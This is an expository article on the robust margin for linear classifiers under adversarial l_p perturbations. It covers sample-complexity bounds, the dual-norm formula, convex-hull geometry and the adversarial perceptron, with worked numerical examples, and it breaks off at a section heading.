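# The robust margin: class separation under adversarial perturbation and the number of examples needed to learn

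## Adversarial perturbations, margins and sample complexity

The robust margin measures how much room remains between two classes of data when an attacker can shift every input by a small amount. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) introduced it in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* for linear classifiers, whose decision boundary is a line, a plane or the equivalent in higher dimensions. They studied how many training examples are needed to learn a classifier that withstands such an attacker, and when robustness requires more examples than accuracy alone.

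Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input, chosen to make a model misclassify an input it had classified correctly. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) point out in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that these perturbations can cause a large drop in the test accuracy of popular models, including deep neural networks. Much of the theory starts with linear classifiers because they are easier to analyse exactly than neural networks.

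### Two clouds and an attacker

In a simple example, the data are points in two squares in the plane. Points in the square with opposite corners (1, 1) and (2, 2) have label +1, and points in the square with opposite corners (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) have label −1. Each example comes from either square with equal probability and is uniformly distributed within it. A learner sees $n$ labelled examples and must output a rule for labelling new points.

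A linear classifier is a rule with a weight vector $w$ and a threshold $b$. It computes the weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ of the $d$ coordinates of an input $x$ and compares it with the threshold:

$$f_{w,b}(x) = +1 \text{ if } \langle w,x\rangle \ge b, \qquad f_{w,b}(x) = -1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Many lines separate the two clouds perfectly, including the vertical axis ($x_1 = 0$) and the falling diagonal ($x_1 + x_2 = 0$).

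The attacker may replace $x$ by any point within distance $r$, the robustness radius. Which points are within reach depends on the norm used to measure distance. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so in the plane these points form a disc around $x$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the attacker may move every coordinate by up to $r$ at once, and in the plane the points within reach form a square of side $2r$. The difference is modest in the plane but grows with the dimension $d$, because the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball lie at Euclidean distance $r\sqrt{d}$ from its centre. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, that distance is about $55r$. Both norms belong to the $\ell_p$ family, $\|x\|_p = (\sum_i |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with $\ell_\infty$ as the limiting case, and $B_p(x,r)$ denotes the ball of radius $r$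 around $x$ in the chosen norm.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues score a classifier $f$ on a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ in two ways. The standard loss is the probability that $f$ gives a random example the wrong label. The robust loss is the probability that it gives the wrong label somewhere within the attacker's reach. With $(x,y)$ standing for a random input and its label, drawn from $\mathcal{D}$:

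$$\mathcal{L}(f,\mathcal{D}) = \Pr\big[\,f(x)\neq y\,\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r(f,\mathcal{D}) = \Pr\big[\,f(x')\neq y \text{ for at least one } x' \text{ in } B_p(x,r)\,\big]$$

Since $x$ lies in its own ball, robust loss is never below standard loss, and the two coincide at $r = 0$. For the clouds one can work out both by hand:

| Boundary | Standard loss | Robust loss, $r=0.5$, either norm | Robust loss, $r=1.25$, $\ell_2$ | Robust loss, $r=1.25$, $\ell_\infty$ |
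|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0.75$ | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

All three lines are perfectly accurate on unperturbed points. The first passes so close to the positive cloud that an attacker with $r = 0.5$ can push a quarter of that cloud across it. A robust classifier exists at this radius, but a learner that chooses $x_1 = 0.75$ has not found it. In the last column, the attacker can use $\ell_\infty$ moves of 1.25 to bring points of both clouds to the origin, so no classifier of any shape can have zero robust loss.

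In learning theory, a problem is realizable if some classifier in the permitted class has zero loss. The clouds are realizable by lines in both the standard sense and the robust sense at $r = 0.5$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the robust property linear $r$-separability.

### The margin and the aspect ratio

The Euclidean distance from a point $x$ to the boundary of $f_{w,b}$ is $|\langle w,x\rangle - b| / \|w\|_2$. The margin $\gamma$ of a distribution is the largest distance that the boundary of a perfectly accurate linear classifier can keep from all the data. In the example, the two clouds come closest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are $2\sqrt{2}$ apart. The best boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining these points, which is the falling diagonal, so $\gamma = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The vertical axis keeps a distance of only 1.

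A learner has only a sample from the distribution, so it applies the same idea to that sample. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) returns the boundary that separates the training examples with the largest margin.

The size of a margin means nothing by itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, note that multiplying all the data by a constant multiplies the margin by the same constant, so one could make it as large as one liked by changing units. The aspect ratio removes the units. It is the Euclidean diameter of the data divided by the margin:

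$$\rho = \frac{\text{diameter}}{\gamma}$$

The clouds have diameter $4\sqrt{2}$, the distance from (2, 2) to (−2, −2), so their aspect ratio is 4. The ratio is at least 2 for any separable data, because points of opposite classes lie at least $2\gamma$ apart.

The classical result about large margins is that the SVM, trained on $n$ random examples, has expected standard loss

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] \le O\!\left(\frac{\rho^2}{n}\right).$$

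The expectation averages over the random draw of the training sample. $O(\cdot)$ denotes an upper bound and $\Omega(\cdot)$ a lower bound, both up to a constant factor. The dimension $d$ does not appear in the bound.

Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, trace the bound to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and give it with an explicit constant:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] \le \frac{1}{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}\right]$$

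Here $R$ is the largest distance of any example from the origin, and both $R$ and $\gamma$ refer to a sample of $n+1$ examples. The argument is short, at least for boundaries through the origin. Suppose we draw $n+1$ examples, set one aside at random, train on the other $n$ and test on the one set aside. The probability of a mistake equals the expected loss, because the held-out example is equivalent to a new one. We therefore only need to count how many of the $n+1$ examples the SVM would get wrong if, for each one, it trained on the other $n$.

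An example that the SVM misclassifies when trained without it must be a support vector, one of the points that determine the boundary, because removing any other point doesn't change the boundary. The SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of support vectors, and with the usual scaling the weights in this sum add up to $1/\gamma^2$. Each misclassified example must have a weight of at least $1/R^2$, so there can be at most $R^2/\gamma^2$ of them.

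For the clouds, $R^2/\gamma^2$ is at most 4, so the expected loss after 99 examples is at most 4%. The aspect-ratio version of the bound uses the diameter instead of the radius and is four times looser here, but of the same order.

### Why the missing dimension is remarkable

Without a margin, the number of examples needed grows with the dimension. The standard tool for showing this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but for any four points there is a labelling they cannot produce. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line separates it from those three. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one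 pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3. More generally, linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$.

In the realizable case this gives an expected loss of order $d/n$. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) use the same leave-one-out argument to derive a bound of $(d+1)/(n+1)$ for the SVM in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*. The argument works because $d+1$ well-chosen examples are always enough to determine the SVM's boundary.

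The same facts read naturally in terms of sample complexity, the smallest number of training examples that brings the expected loss down to a chosen level $\varepsilon$. For standard loss and a learning algorithm $A$,

$$m^{\varepsilon}(A,\mathcal{D}) = \min\{\,n : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(A_S,\mathcal{D})] \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $A_S$ is the classifier that $A$ outputs after training on a sample $S$ of size $n$. The robust sample complexity has $\mathcal{L}_r$ in place of $\mathcal{L}$. By the dimension bound, order $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for the SVM; by the margin bound, order $\rho^2/\varepsilon$.

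In the plane, the dimension bound, $3/(n+1)$, is tighter than the margin bound, $4/(n+1)$. But suppose each point of the clouds gains 9,998 more coordinates, irrelevant to its label, with a combined Euclidean length of at most 1. The old boundary still works, so the margin does not shrink, and $R^2$ rises from 8 to at most 9. The margin bound rises only to $4.5/(n+1)$, but the dimension bound rises to $10{,}001/(n+1)$, which guarantees nothing until the sample has more than 10,000 examples.

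Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a more natural example, classifying short texts by whether they are about sports. If each word in the dictionary is a coordinate, $d$ exceeds 100,000. Weights on a few dozen words are probably enough to classify the texts with reasonable accuracy. On that assumption, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David roughly estimate that the quantity corresponding to $R^2/\gamma^2$ is below 10,000, at least ten times smaller than $d$.

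This is consistent with the result, also in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, that no algorithm can learn an $\varepsilon$-accurate linear classifier with far fewer than $d/\varepsilon$ examples, because that lower bound concerns the worst distribution, and a large margin rules out the worst distributions. For separable data on the unit sphere, Hanneke and Kontorovich show that the best guarantee any algorithm can offer is $\Omega(\min\{d, 1/\gamma^2\}/n)$. A learner can benefit from low dimension or a large margin, whichever helps more, but cannot in general do better than both allow.

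Bounds that hold with high probability, and not just on average, took much longer to prove. In 2020, Hanneke and Kontorovich showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the SVM's loss is of order $(R^2/\gamma^2 + \log(1/\delta))/n$, which removed an extra logarithm from earlier results. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) settled the corresponding question for every linear classifier that has margin $\gamma$ on the training data, whichever algorithm found it. For data within distance 1 of the origin, the paper's bound has a leading term of order $\log(e\gamma^2 n)/(\gamma^2 n)$, and a matching lower bound shows that the logarithm is necessary for this whole class of classifiers, although the maximum-margin boundary avoids it.

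### What a learner may output

The SVM is a proper learner for linear classifiers because it always outputs a member of the class it is learning. An improper learner may output any classifier. For example, it could fit three different lines and classify points by majority vote, which can produce a boundary with corners. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) examines this simple kind of vote as a general learning method.

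In ordinary two-class learning, the distinction between proper and improper learners matters fairly little. Hanneke's 2016 improper learner, which uses majority votes, achieves the optimal sample complexity for every class of finite VC dimension. Proper learners sometimes cannot, but Bousquet and colleagues explain that the shortfall is never more than a factor of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For linear classifiers there is no shortfall, because the SVM, a proper learner, is optimal. With an attacker present, the restriction to proper learners can be a far greater disadvantage.

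Realizability also affects the rate. When every boundary puts a few examples on the wrong side, Hanneke and Kontorovich report that the excess over the best achievable loss shrinks like $\sqrt{\min\{d,1/\gamma^2\}/n}$. Halving the excess then takes four times as many examples, compared with twice as many in the realizable case.

### From accuracy to robustness

All the guarantees above concern standard loss. We have reason to expect them to carry over to adversarial perturbations, since the margin already looks like a measure of robustness. Charles and colleagues describe it as the size of the smallest Euclidean perturbation that makes a linear classifier misclassify some example. They also show that if the attacker can move points by at most $r < \gamma$ in Euclidean distance, the maximum-margin boundary is still at least $\gamma - r$ from every perturbed point. For the diagonal between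 the two clouds, an attacker with $r = 0.5$ reduces the margin from about 1.41 to about 0.91.

This shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that a learner will find one from $n$ examples. The learner's line only approximates the ideal diagonal, and a line with almost no standard loss may still pass within the attacker's reach of many points, as $x_1 = 0.75$ does. The subtraction is also wrong for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because a move of $r$ in each coordinate can bring a point closer to the diagonal by $r\sqrt{2}$, and by up to $r\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found families of data with a fixed aspect ratio on which the number of examples needed for low robust loss grows in proportion to $d$, although the SVM reaches low standard loss at a rate independent of $d$. A similar rate for robust loss therefore requires a quantity other than the ordinary margin.

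## How the robust margin is defined and computed

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the robust margin by replacing each point with the set of inputs that the attacker could turn it into, then measuring the margin between the two enlarged classes.

### From points to neighbourhoods

Write $S^+$ for the set of inputs at which positive examples can occur, and $S^-$ for the corresponding set of negative ones. The robust neighbourhood of a class is the union of the balls of radius $r$ around all its points:

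$$S_r^+ = \bigcup_{x \in S^+} B_p(x,r), \qquad S_r^- = \bigcup_{x \in S^-} B_p(x,r).$$

In the example of the two square clouds, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $r = 0.5$ enlarges the positive square from corners (1, 1) and (2, 2) to corners (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5). A Euclidean attacker with the same radius adds a border of the same width, but with rounded corners.

If a linear boundary separates the two neighbourhoods, no permitted move can carry a point across it, so the classifier has zero robust loss. The robust margin $\gamma_r$ is the largest possible Euclidean distance between such a boundary and the nearer neighbourhood. It exists only for linearly $r$-separable distributions, which are those on which some linear classifier has zero robust loss. At $r = 0$ it is the ordinary margin $\gamma$.

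When $r = 0.5$ in $\ell_\infty$, the nearest corners of the clouds' enlarged squares are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The falling diagonal is about 0.71 from each corner, so $\gamma_r \approx 0.71$, half the ordinary margin of 1.41.

At $r = 1$ the enlarged squares meet at the origin, and the robust margin is zero. The diagonal still has zero robust loss, because a perturbation can move an example onto it only if the example lies exactly at one of the two nearest corners, which has probability zero. So a robust classifier can exist even when the robust margin is zero. Both conditions also hold for the families of data on which robust learning needs more examples as the dimension grows.

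Like the ordinary margin, the robust margin depends on the choice of units. The robust aspect ratio removes them:

$$\rho_r = \frac{\text{Euclidean diameter of } S_r^+ \cup S_r^-}{\gamma_r}.$$

For the clouds at $r = 0.5$ in $\ell_\infty$, the diameter is $5\sqrt{2}$, the distance from (2.5, 2.5) to (−2.5, −2.5), and the ratio is 10, up from 4 without an attacker. An attacker always raises the ratio, because enlarging the classes increases the diameter and reduces the margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust loss after training on $n$ examples is at most of order $\rho_r^2/n$, so the number of examples sufficient to guarantee a given loss grows with the square of the ratio.

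### Why the attack and the margin use different norms

In the definition, an $\ell_p$ norm determines the shape of the balls, and the Euclidean norm measures their distance to the boundary.

The first choice, the attack norm, describes the attacker. If the attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, $\ell_\infty$ is the natural norm; if the total squared change is limited, $\ell_2$ is. The second choice, the norm used to measure the margin, concerns the learner. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the attack norm no longer matters once the neighbourhoods are fixed, since any boundary that separates them is perfectly robust. The learner then only has to separate two sets with a linear boundary, and the classical bounds for that task, including the one for the SVM, use Euclidean distances.

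### A formula with the dual norm

Computing the robust margin directly from its definition would require checking infinitely many points in every ball. For linear classifiers, a short calculation replaces this check.

Take a boundary with a weight vector $w$ of Euclidean length 1 and a threshold $b$. For an example $(x, y)$, the number $y(\langle w,x\rangle - b)$ is the distance from $x$ to the boundary, with a minus sign if $x$ is on the wrong side. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ changes this number by $y\langle w,\delta\rangle$. Hölder's inequality limits the change:

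$$|\langle w, \delta\rangle| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The norm $\ell_q$ is the dual norm of $\ell_p$. For every $w$ some perturbation reaches the limit, so an attacker with radius $r$ can reduce the signed distance by exactly $r\|w\|_q$. The best perturbation depends on the norm:

- For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $q = 1$. The attacker moves every coordinate by $r$, in the direction that the sign of its weight makes harmful, and the reduction is $r(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|)$.
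- For $\ell_2$ attacks, $q = 2$. The attacker moves the point straight towards the boundary, and the reduction is $r$.

The reduction is the same for every example, whatever its position or label. The robust margin is therefore

$$\gamma_r = \max_{\|w\|_2 = 1,\; b}\;\Big[\min_{(x,y)}\, y\big(\langle w,x\rangle - b\big) \;-\; r\,\|w\|_q\Big],$$

where the minimum runs over all points of both classes. The first term is the distance that the boundary keeps from the original data. The second is a charge for the direction of the boundary. If the maximum is negative, no linear classifier is robust at this radius.

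A worst-case Euclidean attack of size $r$ reduces the margin by $r$ whatever the direction of $w$, since $w$ has length 1. The reduction is the same for every boundary, so the maximum-margin boundary is also the most robust one, and $\gamma_r = \gamma - r$.

The $\ell_\infty$ charge does depend on direction. It is only $r$ if $w$ lies along a single coordinate axis, and rises to $r\sqrt{d}$ if all $d$ weights have the same size. This gives a quick estimate,

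$$\gamma - r\sqrt{d} \;\le\; \gamma_r \;\le\; \gamma - r,$$

whenever the left-hand side is positive. In high dimensions the two ends are far apart, so the estimate is often too wide to be useful, and one has to find the best direction.

The clouds are at the unfavourable end of this range, because their best boundary gives both coordinates equal weight. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) contains an example of the opposite case, a test set with positive points at (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) and negative points at (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1). The best direction is (0, 1), with a margin of 1. At $r = 0.5$ an $\ell_\infty$ attacker reduces this margin to 0.5, as a Euclidean attacker would.

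Li and colleagues had already studied this quantity, under the name "mixed-norm margin", for a finite training set and boundaries through the origin. They also show that the $\ell_q$ term acts like a regularizer, a penalty on large weights, because the robust boundary minimises a mixture of the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_q$ norms of $w$ while keeping every training example on the correct side. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the $\ell_q$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, which statisticians use to set unhelpful weights to exactly zero.

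### The distance between two hulls

The robust margin also has a geometric form. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For a few points in the plane, it is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. *A Geometric Algorithm for Scalable Multiple Kernel Learning* (2012) explains that, for ordinary data, finding the maximum-margin boundary is equivalent to finding the shortest distance between the convex hulls of the two classes. The margin is half that distance.

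To see why, let $u$ and $v$ be the closest points of the two hulls, at distance $D$ from each other. A boundary between the hulls has to cross the segment from $u$ to $v$, so it cannot be more than $D/2$ from both ends. The perpendicular bisector of the segment achieves $D/2$, because no point of either hull is closer to it than $u$ and $v$ are. If a point of the first hull, say, were closer, the hull would contain the segment from $u$ to that point, and a short step from $u$ along this segment would lead closer to $v$, which contradicts the choice of $u$ and $v$.

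The same argument applies to the robust neighbourhoods, so

$$\gamma_r = \tfrac12\,\operatorname{dist}_2\!\big(\operatorname{conv} S_r^+,\ \operatorname{conv} S_r^-\big).$$

Enlarging the points and then taking the hull gives the same set as taking the hull and then enlarging it. One can therefore leave the original hulls as they are and give the attacker a single perturbation of twice the size, $r$ for each side:

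$$\gamma_r = \tfrac12\,\min\big\{\|u - v - \delta\|_2 \;:\; u \in \operatorname{conv} S^+,\ v \in \operatorname{conv} S^-,\ \|\delta\|_p \le 2r\big\}.$$

In this form, the attacker cancels as much of the difference between the classes as possible, and the robust margin is half of what is left. The margin is zero if the perturbation can cancel the whole difference, so it is positive exactly when the hulls are more than $2r$ apart in the attacker's norm.

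### Two points and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker

The smallest example that shows the effect of direction has one positive point at (4, 3) and one negative point at (−4, −3), each with probability 1/2. Without an attacker, the maximum-margin boundary passes through the origin, perpendicular to the line joining the points. Its normal direction is $w = (0.8, 0.6)$ and its margin is 5.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker turns each point into a square of side $2r$. By symmetry the best threshold is $b = 0$, and negative weights cannot help, so the formula becomes

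$$\gamma_r = \max_{\|w\|_2=1,\; w \ge 0}\;\big[(4-r)\,w_1 + (3-r)\,w_2\big].$$

When $r$ is below 3, both coefficients are positive. The best $w$ points in the direction $(4-r,\ 3-r)$, and the robust margin is the length of that vector, $\sqrt{(4-r)^2 + (3-r)^2}$. Once $r$ reaches 3, the attacker can cancel the whole difference in the second coordinate. Any weight on this coordinate would then reduce the margin, so the best direction is $(1, 0)$, with a robust margin of $4 - r$.

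The diameter of the two squares together is $2\sqrt{(4+r)^2 + (3+r)^2}$, which gives the robust aspect ratio:

| $r$ | Best direction | Robust margin | Margin left in direction (0.8, 0.6) | Squared robust aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.60) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.83, 0.55) | 3.61 | 3.60 | 13 |
| 2 | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 | 2.20 | 49 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 340 |
| 3.8 | (1, 0) | 0.20 | −0.32 | 10,700 |

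Against a weak attacker, the maximum-margin direction is almost as good as the best one. At $r = 1$, its robust margin is less than 0.01 below the best. But its robust margin falls by 1.4 for every unit of $r$, because its weights add up to 1.4, and reaches zero at $r = 5/1.4 \approx 3.57$. A lemma in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) shows more generally that the maximum-margin direction keeps a positive robust margin as long as $r$ is less than $\gamma$ divided by its dual norm.

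Beyond the threshold, the maximum-margin boundary is no longer robust, but another boundary may be. At $r = 3.8$, the attacker can push both points across the maximum-margin boundary, so its robust loss is 1 even though its standard loss is 0. The vertical axis, with direction (1, 0), has zero robust loss at the same radius. It is only 4 from the original points, so its ordinary margin is smaller than that of the maximum-margin boundary.

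At $r = 4$, the two squares touch along part of the vertical axis and the formula gives 0. Unlike in the example of the clouds, no classifier is robust here, because each point has probability 1/2 and the attacker can move both to the same input.

An analysis that used Euclidean distance throughout would already have gone wrong at $r = 3.8$. The attacker can then move a point anywhere within a square of side 7.6, and the smallest disc that contains this square has a radius of 5.37. That radius exceeds the margin of 5, so treating the attacker as a Euclidean one with that radius would suggest that no robust line exists.

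Rotating the data also shows that the ordinary margin and the radius alone don't determine the robust margin. A rotation leaves the ordinary margin at 5 and the ordinary aspect ratio at 2, but it changes how close together an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can bring the two points. At $r = 3.8$, the robust margin is 0.2 in the original position and 1.2 with the points at (5, 0) and (−5, 0). With the points at about (3.54, 3.54) and (−3.54, −3.54), the attacker can move both to the origin, so no robust classifier exists.

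Most of the growth in the aspect ratio comes from the shrinking margin. Between $r = 0$ and $r = 3.8$ the diameter roughly doubles, from 10 to 20.7, while the margin falls by a factor of 25. The learning bound grows with the square of the ratio, so the last small increases in the attacker's strength raise it the most. This distribution is far easier to learn than the bound implies, because a learner that has seen both of its points has nothing more to learn about it.

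### How the dimension can return

Unlike the ordinary aspect ratio, the robust aspect ratio $\rho_r$ can depend on the number of coordinates $d$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, even though $d$ does not appear explicitly in the definition of the margin or the diameter. The attacker's ball has a Euclidean diameter of $2r\sqrt{d}$, which is part of the numerator of $\rho_r$.

Suppose two points in 3,072 dimensions differ only in one coordinate, which is 2 for one point and −2 for the other. Every other coordinate is 0 for both, and the attack radius is $r = 1$. The robust margin is $2 - 1 = 1$. The points' neighbourhoods are cubes of side 2, and their union has a diameter of about 111, nearly all of it from coordinates irrelevant to the label. The squared robust aspect ratio is 12,320.

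If instead the points differ in every coordinate, with one point equal to 2 in each and the other equal to −2, the margin also grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so the dimension cancels and the squared ratio is 36. Without an attacker, the squared ratio is 4 in both cases.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a bound of order $\rho_r^2/n$ is independent of the dimension $d$ only if the evidence about the label is spread over many coordinates, or if $r$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the margin. Euclidean attacks don't introduce this dependence on dimension, because the enlargement adds at most $2r$ to the diameter in any dimension.

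### Computing the robust margin of a sample

For a finite set of examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the formula turns into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve:

$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\big(\langle w, x_i\rangle - b\big) - r\|w\|_q \ge t \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \|w\|_2 \le 1.$$

When $r = 0$, this is the problem that Vandenberghe and Skaf (2005) solve in a short program written to accompany the textbook *Convex Optimization*. Accounting for the attacker adds only the dual-norm term.

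The condition $\|w\|_2 \le 1$ replaces $\|w\|_2 = 1$. This makes no difference when the robust margin is positive, because if $w$ were shorter than 1, scaling $w$ and $b$ up together would increase $t$. It also makes the problem convex: each constraint requires a linear function minus a norm to be at least $t$, and the solutions of such a constraint form a convex set. Any local optimum is therefore a global one. If the best value is $t = 0$, no boundary separates the sample with a positive robust margin.

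Li and colleagues use an equivalent form, which they call the robust SVM. With a threshold added, it reads

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\big(\langle w,x_i\rangle - b\big) \ge 1 + r\|w\|_q \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The robust margin is then $1/\|w\|_2$. In the two-point example at $r = 3.8$, the solution is $w = (5, 0)$, so the robust margin is 1/5. The left-hand side of the constraint is 20, and the right-hand side is $1 + 3.8 \times 5 = 20$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, replacing each $|w_j|$ with an extra variable and two linear constraints gives a quadratic program, the same type of problem as the ordinary SVM.

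When the enlarged classes overlap, the constraints have no solution. A soft-margin version penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. The version in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) uses Euclidean balls, stays convex and allows each training example its own radius, which suits data whose measurements vary in reliability. With unequal radii, even Euclidean perturbations can change which boundary is best.

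A robust margin computed from a sample tends to overestimate that of the underlying distribution, and a robust aspect ratio computed the same way tends to be an underestimate. This is because a sample contains only some of the points that can occur, so its neighbourhoods are smaller and the gap between them is at least as large.

### Separation without a straight boundary

Data are linearly $r$-separable if some linear classifier has zero robust loss on them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution $r$-separated if any two points of different classes are at least $2r$ apart in the attacker's norm. Unlike linear $r$-separability, $r$-separation does not restrict the shape of the boundary.

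Linear $r$-separability implies $r$-separation, apart from points of probability zero. If two points of opposite classes were less than $2r$ apart, the attacker could move both to the midpoint between them, and no classifier could classify both correctly.

The converse is false, because data can be $r$-separated and still have no robust margin. The standard counterexample is the XOR pattern, with positive points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Points of opposite classes are at least 2 apart in both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, so the data are $r$-separated for every $r$ up to 1. But the segment joining the positive points crosses the segment joining the negative points at the origin, so the convex hulls of the two classes intersect. No line therefore separates the classes, even without an attacker, and the robust margin does not exist at any radius.

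Yang and colleagues prove that $r$-separation is enough for some robust classifier to exist. For two classes, their construction labels an input by the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\operatorname{dist}(x, S^-) - \operatorname{dist}(x, S^+)}{2r}.$$

A positive point is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the other, so $f$ is at least 1 there. Moving the point by $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so $f$ changes by at most 1. The attacker can therefore at worst reduce $f$ to 0, which is a tie, and if the classes are more than $2r$ apart, $f$ stays positive. For the XOR data, the resulting classifier gives one label to the upper right and lower left quadrants and the other label to the remaining two.

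This classifier requires complete knowledge of both classes. Yang and colleagues note that it resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, but differs from it on any finite sample. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how many examples a learner would need to find one.

Linear $r$-separability requires the convex hulls of the two classes to be $2r$ apart, whereas $r$-separation requires this only of their points. The two properties are equivalent for the two-point example and the square clouds, because each class is already convex.

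Kernel classifiers apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, often in a space of much higher dimension, and can sometimes separate classes that no linear boundary separates in the original space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the robust aspect ratio to kernel classifiers by measuring it in the transformed space. In the XOR data, for example, the feature $x_1x_2$ is 1 at both positive points and −1 at both negative points, so the ordinary margin in the transformed space is 1. If an $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves each coordinate by up to $r < 1$, the feature at a positive point can fall to $(1-r)^2$ or rise to $(1+r)^2$. At $r = 0.5$, the robust margin is 0.25 and the robust aspect ratio is 18. The perturbed inputs no longer form a ball of fixed size around each point in the transformed space, so subtracting $r\|w\|_q$ no longer gives the robust margin.

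### Other meanings of "robust margin"

The robust margin described here is a property of the data, given a norm and a radius, so it has a value even if no classifier has been trained. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* uses the term in nearly the same sense, for a finite dataset and boundaries through the origin.

Other papers use similar terms to describe a trained model. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines a margin as the distance from an input to a classifier's decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) compares this distance with the model's logit margin, a difference between the scores the model assigns to the classes. If the distance and the logit margin rank all inputs in the same order, a threshold on the logit margin is enough to identify the inputs that an attacker of a given strength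 could successfully alter.

The distance from a point to a model's decision boundary depends on training. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that during adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed examples, the boundary moves away from some vulnerable points and closer to others. The dataset's robust margin does not change.

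*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses "robust margin" to mean how confident a model's correct predictions remain under attack. An image classifier trained to resist attack averaged 0.768 on this measure. The measure involves no distance in the input space, so this number does not indicate how far apart the classes of images are. It also cannot be compared with a radius or with the values in the table above.

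## Guarantees when the robust margin is large

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove their bound of order $\rho_r^2/n$ with a simple algorithm, the adversarial perceptron. The ordinary perceptron learns a linear classifier by correcting one mistake at a time. The adversarial version also corrects mistakes that appear only when an attacker moves the input.

### The adversarial perceptron

Suppose first that the best boundary passes through the origin, so the classifier needs no threshold. The algorithm goes through the training sample once:

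1. Start with the weight vector $w = 0$.
2. For the next example $(x, y)$, find the point $z$ within distance $r$ of $x$ at which $y\langle w, z\rangle$ is smallest.
3. If $y\langle w, z\rangle \le 0$, replace $w$ with $w + yz$. Otherwise leave $w$ unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sample runs out, then output the classifier with weights $w$ and threshold 0.

Step 2 is an attack on the current classifier. It needs no search because the dual-norm formula gives the smallest value, $y\langle w,x\rangle - r\|w\|_q$. With $r = 0$ the algorithm is the ordinary perceptron.

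In the earlier example, with one positive point at (4, 3) and one negative point at (−4, −3), the maximum-margin boundary has robust loss 1 at $r = 3.8$ in $\ell_\infty$, although a robust boundary exists. The two points are mirror images, so $yx = (4, 3)$ for both and their order does not matter. When $w = 0$, every point in the ball is an equally strong attack, and we let the algorithm use $x$ itself.

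| Weights before the example | $y\langle w,x\rangle$ | $r\|w\|_1$ | Score after the attack | Weights after the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (4, 3) |
| (4, 3) | 25 | 26.6 | −1.6 | (4.2, 2.2) |
| (4.2, 2.2) | 23.4 | 24.32 | −0.92 | (4.4, 1.4) |
| (4.4, 1.4) | 21.8 | 22.04 | −0.24 | (4.6, 0.6) |
| (4.6, 0.6) | 20.2 | 19.76 | 0.44 | no change |

The ordinary perceptron would stop at (4, 3), which classifies both points correctly. The adversarial perceptron keeps updating, each time adding the attacked point $yz = (0.2, -0.8)$. This shifts weight away from the second coordinate, where the attacker can cancel the whole difference between the classes. After four updates the classifier is robust.

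### Why the updates must stop

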